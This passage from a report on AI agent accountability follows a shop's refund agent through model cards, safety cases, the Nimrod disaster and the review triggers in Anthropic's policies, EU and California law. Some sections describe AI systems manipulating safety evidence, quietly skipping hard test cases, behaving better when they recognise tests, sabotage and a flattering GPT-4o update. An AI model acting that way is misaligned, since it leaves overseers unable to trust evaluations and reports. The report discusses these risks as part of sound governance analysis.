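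Part of the gap may come from differences in the questions. Ivanti asked about agents inside IT departments, where records are probably best. The other survey dates from late 2025, and the security vendor Zenity paid for it and helped write the questions. Both surveys rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, so neither figure is a reliable count.

Only 42% of the same Ivanti respondents said that accountability held up in practice, which makes the 85% less reassuring. *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals that suggests one reason. When an agent does something unintended, 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible and 25% hold developers responsible, while 15% of respondents weren't sure. Only 18% turn first to the business or product owner, the sort of person who signs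 as deployment owner.

In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners said that deployers struggle to oversee every agent. They feared that agents would set themselves endless tasks with no clear owner to shut them down. Making one senior executive responsible for all the agents doesn't solve this. In an IBM study of 2,000 technology executives, reported by CIO Dive, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control.

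### Signing for someone else's model

The shop might run its refund, stock-ordering and website agents on the same rented model. The World Economic Forum warns that one flaw in a shared model can affect every agent built on it. Three pairs of owners could each accept a small risk without noticing that all three agents might fail on the same day. The playbook asks organisations to consider shared components when they rate an agent's risk. A register that listed the model under each agent would show the shop which approvals to reopen when the provider reports a flaw.

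The owners usually can't look inside the model to find such a flaw. IMDA notes that a deployer may struggle even to learn what information an outside company's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations and how it stores data. It advises deployers to ask for disclosures and for logs of the agent's actions. If the provider can't supply enough, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do. Some information is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products, including how their developers evaluate them and what safety features they have.

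The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, reduces what it needs to know about an agent that comes with outside software by confining the agent to that software by default. The agent then can't act across the company's other systems. The $50 block in the shop's payment system is a similar restriction, but it doesn't prevent bad decisions on smaller refunds. If the agent refused refunds to customers who wrote in broken English, every payment would stay within the limit, and the owners would find out only if someone had tested for it or enough customers complained.

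## The evidence a signer relies on: model cards, system cards and safety cases

The two people who sign for the refund agent can't inspect the model inside it, so they rely on documents the developer publishes about the model and others the shop's engineers write after testing the agent. A signer who mistakes a description of the model for an argument that the agent is safe may approve an agent whose safety nobody has examined.

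### Model cards, system cards and agent cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model. It lists the model's intended uses, the data its makers tested it on, its known limitations, and its error rates for different groups of people. A model that recognises faces well on average may do badly on dark-skinned women, and a buyer can find this out only if the makers break the results down by group.

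A system card covers a model, the product around it and its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. An agent card adds the agent's tools, permissions and memory. Companies use these names loosely, so a signer has to check what a card covers. The examples in this table are invented.

| Document | What it describes | What the shop could learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
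| Model card | The model alone | The model reads printed receipts well and handwritten ones badly | Whether the agent applies the shop's refund rules |
| System card | The model and its built-in safeguards | How often hidden instructions in a document misled it in the developer's tests | Whether the shop's own instructions weaken the safeguards |
| Agent card | The model with tools, memory and permissions | The agent can issue refunds and keeps notes on customers | Whether the shop can afford the agent's mistakes |

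None of these cards alone shows whether a particular use is acceptable. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, argues that test scores carry no public weight unless some document states which decisions they can justify. For the refund agent, the shop's profile does this by setting a pass mark of 97% on old tickets.

Frontier developers' safety documents often focus on dangers much larger than a bad refund. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Samadi describes two internal reports behind the company's published claims. One assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and the other matches the routes to severe harm with safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. OpenAI publishes the scope of its testing, the results, its reasons for release and, for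 the more dangerous models, the safeguards. The shop's manager could learn from this whether the model gives dangerous help with biology, but probably not whether it accepts forged receipts.

Anthropic publishes a system card with an individual release, while its Risk Reports cover many models together, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Under its policy, each Risk Report must give the test results and safeguards for each model and the remaining risk for each threat. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards have changed since the previous report and explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. That judgement concerns catastrophic risks, so the shop still has to make its own judgement about refunds. Anthropic promises to track later changes to its safeguards and report noteworthy ones, but generally in a subsequent Risk Report, so a deployer could rely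 on an outdated description for months.

Developers publish much less about many agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that the developers of 25 of its 30 products disclosed no results from internal safety tests. It found no information about third-party testing for 23 products, and only four of the 30 had a system card for the agent itself. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but a deployer can't base its sign-off on results it hasn't seen.

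Even thorough documents go out of date. Jenkins and colleagues cite software engineers' complaints about obsolete documentation and studies of code repositories whose documentation no longer matches the code. They also warn that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the important events happened earlier, in a tool call or a delegated task, and that another company may hold the logs.

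### A safety case for the refund agent

Someone still has to use the descriptions in model cards and system cards to argue for a decision. A safety case sets out that argument and its evidence for one use in one setting. The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* distinguishes the safety case from a safety case report, which summarises the case at a particular time.

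Safety cases became widespread in Britain after the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 set goals for employers instead of prescribing every solution. The offshore oil industry had to adopt them after the 1988 explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, wanted operators to use a safety case to show themselves that their activities were safe.

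Suppose the shop's engineers write a safety case for the refund agent. Their top claim is that the agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without staff involvement, because its mistaken refunds will cost no more than $500 a day on average, it treats customers fairly, and staff can stop it quickly. Five sub-claims support this claim. All the figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | If the model changes |
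|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system limits each loss | It rejected all 50 forbidden requests in a trial | The agent has no other way to give away money | The evidence stands, but the assumption needs checking |
| The agent decides nearly all tickets correctly | 485 of 500 old tickets | New tickets resemble old ones, and about 200 arrive each day | The evidence lapses |
| The agent refuses forged receipts | No refund on any of 300 forgeries | Forgers keep to known methods | The evidence lapses |
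| The agent treats customers alike | The same decisions on 100 pairs of requests, one in fluent and one in broken English | The pairs resemble what customers write | The evidence lapses |
| Staff can notice trouble and stop the agent | Staff cut off its access within four minutes in a drill | Trouble shows up in the daily refund total | The drill stands, but the alarm needs checking |

The $500 figure depends on the first two sub-claims. The agent got 3% of the old tickets wrong, so the shop can expect about six mistakes in 200 tickets. Even if every mistake is a full $50 refund paid wrongly, the total is $300 a day. Because the test covered only 500 tickets, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 4.9%. That would cost about $490 a day, which is just inside the limit.

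Now the developer retires the model and the shop switches to its successor. The results on old tickets, forged receipts and broken English all came from the old model, so the engineers repeat those tests. The new model gets 470 of the 500 old tickets right, or 94%. At that rate the agent would make about twelve mistakes a day, which could cost $600. The test evidence no longer supports the top claim, although the payment system still blocks every refund above $50. The engineers could examine the 30 mistakes, since some may be unfair refusals that cost the shop no money directly. Until they do, the owners have no grounds for renewing their approval.

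The trial of forbidden requests tested the payment system, so its result still holds with a new model. The assumption that goes with it is less likely to hold. Suppose the shop honours any discount code that customer service sends a customer. The old model never offered one, so nobody thought about it. A new model that offered discount codes to angry customers would give away money by a route the payment system doesn't check.

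The drill also still counts, because the shop hasn't changed the switch. But the alarm goes off when the daily refund total jumps. If the new model wrongly refused hundreds of honest customers, the total would fall and the alarm would not go off.

The engineers could not tell from a folder of the same five test reports which results the new model had undermined. The Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were often similarly just collections of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

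### Keeping the argument current

Developers of frontier models also use safety cases. According to Samadi, Google DeepMind adds one to its risk assessment when a model reaches what it calls a critical capability level. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also rest on arguments for safety, and the company acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

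Its recommendation on sabotage by AI systems shows how a safety argument can fail when a model becomes more capable. At first, a developer may be able to argue that its models lack the ability to carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. If a better model has that ability, the developer would need some combination of monitoring, restrictions on what models can access, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive people. This evidence is harder to produce, because a model that behaved well in tests might behave differently after release.

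*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says earlier work on safety cases for AI alignment offers a valuable way to think about deployment risks, but argues that a safety case has to follow a system's capabilities throughout the system's life. It proposes building on established safety engineering practice, and traces an example argument from its top goal to evidence in published research.

Some researchers want software to do part of the updating through a dynamic safety case, in which changes in live evidence can alter the status of a claim. The refund agent's engineers might check 100 decisions a week and mark the sub-claim about tickets as unsupported if the error rate rose above 5%, since ten mistakes a day could cost the full $500. They would still need to check that the sample was fair and came from the current version.

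*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains why it is hard to keep a safety case up to date for frontier models. Live systems produce too much evidence, revising the argument automatically is computationally complex, and the field has no unified standards for managing updates. Also, if software rewrites the argument every night, the signer may have approved a version that no longer exists. The shop could avoid this by letting software withdraw support for a claim but requiring a person to restore it.

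### The safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling and exploded. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod already had a safety case, which took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

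Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss of the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 for two years before publishing *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the accident to design changes made around 1969, 1979 and 1989. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot duct. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk, and the loss would have been avoided.

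Three organisations had worked on the case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, handled the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished. The fire hazard was among those left open and unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

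Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. In November 2004, while they were still working on it, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists them: some authors had set out to give the desired answer, auditors had tended to check how a case was produced rather than the case itself, and finished documents had gone unused.

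Safety engineers disagree about how much the method was to blame for this. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) takes the Nimrod as evidence that safety cases are crucial, but only if people use them effectively. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more critical. She argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

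Haddon-Cave kept the method but wanted to call the documents "Risk Cases", though Britain's military regulator still uses the name "safety case". He also wanted organisations to write them in-house and keep them short and easy to understand. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he urged people to keep asking questions such as "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?".

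The shop could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake. If the old model had run for a year without a serious complaint, the manager might assume its successor was safe and treat the new tests as a formality. To address Leveson's objection, the risk owner could ask a colleague outside the project to spend a week trying to get money out of the agent. The colleague would look for evidence against the safety case's top claim, which the people who wrote the case have less reason to do.

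### Britain's named duty holders

Haddon-Cave also found that the ministry's complexity had diluted responsibility until it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. He recommended clearly identified duty holders at three levels, from the top of each service to the individual unit. The ministry accepted this and set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator in April 2010.

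The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* defines the role in detail:

- The head of each service appoints the duty holders below by name. The appointees formally accept their responsibilities, and the regulator endorses them on evidence of their training and experience.
- An operating duty holder, normally a two-star officer, owns the safety case for each type of aircraft in their charge and is personally and legally accountable for its safe operation.
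- Duty holders should stop routine flying if they can't show that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.
- The ordinary chain of command may not direct them, or try to influence them, on these safety responsibilities.
- When responsibility for a safety case passes to someone else, the organisation must review the whole case.

The regulator also expects operating duty holders to have "all the levers necessary" to manage the risk. If senior officials overrule a duty holder's objection during annual budget planning, a named high-ranking person should be responsible for that decision, but even that person can't require the duty holder to accept the risk. In an operational emergency, a commander may order flights beyond the duty holder's limits but has to justify the decision.

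An equivalent rule at the shop would help the head of finance risk. A sales director who wanted the agent to issue $500 refunds could still overrule an objection, but only in writing and by personally accepting the extra risk.

The evidence that duty holders have made flying safer is limited. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, a 2012 official audit by the MAA External Audit Panel, found that duty holders understood risk to life and that the idea appeared to be embedded at their level. The regulator recognised that it still had work to do at lower levels, and it had never had its full number of staff. The panel checked whether the ministry had carried out the recommendations but didn't compare accident rates before and after.

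Later evidence is mixed. In 2016 a routine inspection found serious wiring problems in the RAF's six Sentry surveillance aircraft, and the whole fleet stopped flying. That is what should happen when an operator can't show that an aircraft is safe, but the consultancy Aerossurance doesn't say that a duty holder made the decision. After a 2017 seminar on ageing aircraft, Aerossurance questioned how much had changed since 2006, though it praised the action of a newly appointed airworthiness official.

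### Tying evidence to a version

Test results describe the exact system the engineers tested. For the refund agent, that means a particular model version, instructions, tools and settings. If the report names only the model, the owners can't tell whether the provider has updated it since the test, or whether a colleague has changed the instructions.

The engineers could record the model's full version identifier, the date, the list of tools and a digital fingerprint of the instructions. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small edit to the file almost certainly changes it. Before signing, the manager could compare the record with the agent about to go live. If the provider doesn't offer a fixed version, the engineers can only attest to how the agent behaved on the day of the test.

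Investigators need the same record after a failure. Jenkins and colleagues argue that accountability depends on being able to reconstruct the model version, the approvals and the circumstances in which an agent acted. They also point out that detailed logs can become surveillance. The refund agent's logs would contain customers' names, purchases and complaints, so the shop might let investigators read the full text but show the manager only version numbers and results.

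### Evidence that AI systems helped to produce

AI systems increasingly help to write tests, grade the answers and analyse the results. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a stage at which they do much of the research behind risk assessments and may also be very good at deception. It recommends that developers at that stage carefully analyse whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. It also describes a nearer-term risk that a model inside an AI company could have opportunities to influence the evidence about its successor's safety.

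An AI system could also weaken the evidence by doing poor work without disclosing it. For example, if it skipped the hardest cases in a safety test, the report might still look complete, and a person who read only the report would have no reason to doubt it.

Suppose an AI system had produced the shop's 300 forged receipts and also graded the refund agent's responses. A perfect score could mean that the agent was good at spotting forgeries, that the forgeries were crude, or that the grader had missed some mistakes. The engineers could investigate by making some forgeries themselves and regrading a random sample of the responses by hand. They could also give the grader a few responses they knew were wrong and see whether it caught them. In the attestation, the test engineer should state which parts of the evidence an AI system produced and which of those parts a person checked.

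## When a changed model needs a new review

After the shop changed the refund agent's model, its engineers had to repeat three sets of tests. A frontier developer has a much bigger job. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full round of tests for dangerous capabilities and the decision that followed. Developers can't spend a month on every small update, so they need a rule for which changes call for a full review.

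The rule for when a changed model needs a new review can depend on the amount of computation used in training, on test scores, on the time since the last review, or on someone's judgement that the model has become significantly more capable.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | A bigger training run, before anyone has a model to test | Gains from better methods | Shift work to a kind of training that doesn't count |
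| Measured capability | Gains from any source, if the tests cover them | Skills nobody tested, and models that act differently in tests | Choose easy tests, or make little effort to get the model's best performance |
| Elapsed time | Small changes that add up | A jump soon after a review | Rush the tests, or release just after a review |
| Judgement | Changes that no number anticipated | Anything the judge would rather not see | Decide that a gain isn't significant |

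Since 2023 Anthropic has used the last three, along with an adjusted form of the first.

### Counting computation

Under a training-input trigger, a model needs a review when its developer uses more than a set amount of computation to train it. The developer can estimate that amount before training starts, so the review can begin before a dangerous model exists. The trigger works best if developers keep building models in the same way. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula predicts accuracy on several popular tests from the amount of training computation alone, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed.

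Developers often change their methods. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments writing AI laws largely assumed better models would come from more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

Jared Kaplan (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that this count includes training after pretraining. A commenter on that post notes that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more.

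IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ training operations can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but outsiders can't easily check the claim, since the big developers usually keep their training computation secret. A regulator that uses a computation threshold therefore has to get the figure from the company it regulates.

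Companies can also dispute what counts as capabilities work. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of the computation that goes into making models more capable. The definition is meant to hold up even if companies relabel their work to avoid it, and to include some harmless work rather than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Under a looser definition, a developer could classify part of a training run as product development and stay below a limit on that work.

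### Anthropic's fourfold rule

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, tried to account for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools.

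Suppose a developer trains a new model six months after the last one it tested, using 1.5 times as much computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, it rises by a factor of about 2.45 (the square root of six) in six months.

- After six months: 1.5 × 6^(6/12) = 1.5 × 2.45 ≈ 3.7
- After seven months: 1.5 × 6^(7/12) = 1.5 × 2.84 ≈ 4.3

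The model trained after six months falls short of the fourfold threshold, but the one trained a month later crosses it with no extra computation. Even if the developer never increased its computation, better methods alone would take its models past the threshold in just over nine months.

These results depend heavily on the sixfold estimate. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, the developer in the example would reach the line after almost eleven months, and if it rose tenfold, after about five. A single yearly figure also may not suit every model. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large models much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer that measured the technique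 only in small experiments would badly underestimate how far its next big model had advanced.

Anthropic planned to avoid this by tracking a model's performance, for example by its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text), and then working out how much computation the old methods would have needed to match it. So although the rule was written in terms of computation, its trigger was really measured capability.

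In its first policy, Anthropic also explained why a fourfold increase was supposed to be safe. It meant its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that just missed triggering the warning could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

A year later Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and found that, in one area, it had not explicitly designed its tests to provide the sixfold margin. Its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. That undermined the safety argument for the fourfold interval, at least in that area, though Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal.

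### A number and a clock

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, saved the full round of tests for models that were "notably more capable" than the last model to go through one. Anthropic defined the phrase in two ways, and either was enough:

1. The model did notably better on automated tests in risky areas, which meant a rise of "4x or more in Effective Compute".
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

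The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full round at any time. For a model that met neither definition, the policy read "no further testing is necessary". Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept the same wording. A full round ended in a report to the chief executive and the officer, who decided whether the model was still safely below the dangerous level. A model that met either definition therefore needed a new decision by two identified people.

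The rule compared each new model with the last fully tested one, which made it hard to evade with small steps. Suppose a developer fully tests a model and then releases four more, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. No single step looks remarkable, but the fourth release has about five times the effective compute of the tested model and needs a full review.

The second definition was based on elapsed time because Anthropic had no good way to measure how much capability fine-tuning added. Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six after finishing one set of tests three days late. It explains in the policy's change log that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly or improving their methods.

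Under ordinary conditions, the time limit would usually have expired before a model reached the fourfold threshold. The latest version of the policy gives an example in which computation and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes between seven and eight months. If progress doubled in speed, which the policy defines as fitting two years of progress into one, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and reach the threshold in less than four months. The fourfold threshold therefore protected mainly against a sudden acceleration.

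### What the number missed

Effective compute had a blind spot that has grown since 2023. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, but developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks such as coding and learns from the results. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures for four OpenAI models from his article, with scores on an index of general capability:

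| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. A review trigger based on loss would have counted o1 as no advance on GPT-4o and singled out GPT-4.5, which had by far the lowest loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

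Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but, according to oaoage's summary, warned that a company could change its loss figure by arranging training or formatting the test differently. A cap on loss could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

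Tests of finished models capture the effects of reinforcement learning only if the testers make a serious effort. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could leave out the same techniques on purpose, and the scores alone would not show this.

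The model itself can also make test scores misleading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, more testing of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

### Reviews by the calendar

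Scheduling reviews by date requires no measurement, and it also catches new discoveries about a model that hasn't changed. If users find a way of prompting an old model that makes it much better at writing malicious software, a trigger based on training computation won't prompt a new review, and people may not think to repeat the tests until the next scheduled one.

A fixed interval between reviews covers more change when progress speeds up. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. It found that the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, whereas the best score among non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year. A review every six months would have covered about 3 points of progress at the slower rate and covers about 7 at the faster one. To keep the amount of change between reviews constant,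 a developer would have to hold them more than twice as often, or less than three months apart, and Anthropic had already found three months too short for careful work.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also required the chief executive and the officer to review and re-approve stronger safeguards at least once a year after first approving them. The manager's twelve-month expiry date on the refund agent works the same way.

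### "Significantly more capable"

By early 2026, judgement was already replacing measurement. Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold for models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. In February the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that reaching that conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the abilities of Claude Opus 4.5, but had given no numerical cutoff.

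Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. Version 3.4, which is still current, has a calendar trigger and two triggers that rest on judgement:

- Risk Reports come out every three to six months, whatever has changed.
- When Anthropic publicly releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.
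- When Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all the models it has analysed, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

Without the separate analyses, the public might wait seven months to read about the risks of a model released just after a Risk Report's cut-off date. The cut-off can be 30 days before the report is published, and the next report could come six months after publication.

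The change lets Anthropic consider reinforcement learning, better tools and anything else that effective compute missed when it judges a model. Every public model now goes into the next Risk Report, including those that would have needed no further testing because they fell below the old threshold. The internal trigger also matters more during the pause that Amodei announced in November. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause covers the general release of new advanced models. The public-release trigger therefore has no new advanced models to apply to, but staff may go on using stronger models inside the company.

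Anthropic gave up a limit on its own discretion. Under version 2.0, the officer could use judgement to add a review but not to skip one, because a fourfold rise required full tests whatever the officer thought. Now, outside the regular reports, a review depends on the company deciding that a difference is significant, and the policy doesn't define "significantly". For an internal model, the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, so two months of staff debate about whether the risk is significantly greater wouldn't count towards them.

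The baseline has also become easier to move, because an analysis in a release's system card is now enough to move it. Four models, each somewhat better than the last, could each come with a system card and never trigger a separate analysis. The public would still have four system cards to read, so the loss is smaller than if nobody had analysed the models. But Anthropic says it holds its Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than its system cards.

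Judgements are also hard to define precisely in writing. Since February, Anthropic has twice revised its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. In April it clarified that a doubling of progress meant faster growth in what AI can do, which might not happen even if researchers became twice as productive. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were making a dramatic difference but overall progress was steady or slowing. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each revision may be reasonable, but the same company writes the definition, applies it and has to act on the result.

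An outside reviewer can check the judgement but may not be able to show the public why it agrees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together.

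Anthropic could keep the benefits of judgement and recover much of what it lost by using a numerical threshold as a minimum. A set rise on a published capability index would always require an analysis, and the officer could demand one sooner. The threshold would still miss some changes, but nobody could use judgement to avoid an analysis once it was reached.

### Substantial modification in EU law

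The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a legal trigger for a new signature, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

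The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It defines this as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count. Medical-device regulators also use this idea.

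A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must assess the system again if it replaces the underlying model with a less accurate one and the original assessment didn't cover the replacement. A customer that makes a substantial modification legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The provider must also draw up and sign a declaration that the system conforms, keep it up to date, and hold it for ten years. The declaration must include the signer's name and function and identify the party on whose behalf they sign. This comes close to the named attestation that sign-off schemes require. But the provider, usually a company, assumes responsibility for compliance by issuing the declaration. The Act doesn't specify how senior the signer must be or what they must have read.

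None of this applies yet to most high-risk systems. The original date was 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and lifts. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. This gives a provider a reason to launch early and then avoid big changes, even ones that would make the system safer. The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so the shop would have to decide for itself which changes call for a new review.

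General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules that have applied since August 2025. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, as a rough test, if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The company's duties then cover only what it changed. Under the same guidelines, the original developer's own updates don't create a new model, but the developer's duties continue.

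The one-third test is predictable, but computation is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety. Anthropic's version 2.2 notes that fine-tuning can probably bypass or remove a model's safeguards easily. A company could do this with a tiny fraction of the original computation, far below one-third.

### California's rule for modified models

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law does not require anyone to approve the release.

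The law doesn't define a substantial modification. Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer can choose a fourfold rule, a test score or its own judgement. Readers can at least compare the company's conduct with the rule it chose. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework, though it would be hard to show that a company had broken a vague rule.

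The rule also covers only frontier models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 may fall below that threshold. If so, the law would not require a report even for a drastic modification to one of them. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

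A model that only staff use also doesn't need a transparency report. Large developers must instead send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is normally due every three months, whether or not a model has changed, and the public doesn't see it.

### A change in behaviour alone

A model can become more dangerous or less useful without becoming more capable. It might start to hide its mistakes, treat some customers worse than others, or flatter its users, as GPT-4o did after an update in 2025.

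| Rule | Would a change in behaviour alone trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourfold rise in effective compute | No |
| Anthropic's public-release trigger in version 3.4 | No, because the model must be "significantly more capable" |
| Anthropic's internal trigger in version 3.4 | Yes, if the company decides that the risks are significantly greater |
| EU rule for high-risk systems | Yes, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
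| The Commission's one-third test | Not unless the change took enough computation |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Only if the developer's own framework counts it |

The same change can set off one of Anthropic's two judgement triggers but not the other. If a new internal model were no more capable than the last but much more willing to deceive people, the risk of sabotage could rise enough to require an analysis within 30 days. If Anthropic then released that model, the public-release trigger would not apply, because the model would be no more capable. The next Risk Report would still have to cover the model's behaviour, but that could be months later.

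The EU's high-risk rule does better here because it depends on whether the system still meets the requirements, whatever caused the change. If an update made software for ranking job applicants start marking down older people, the provider might have to assess it again even if the software had become no more capable. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers of the most advanced models should also update their safety reports when either a model's tendencies or its abilities change materially.

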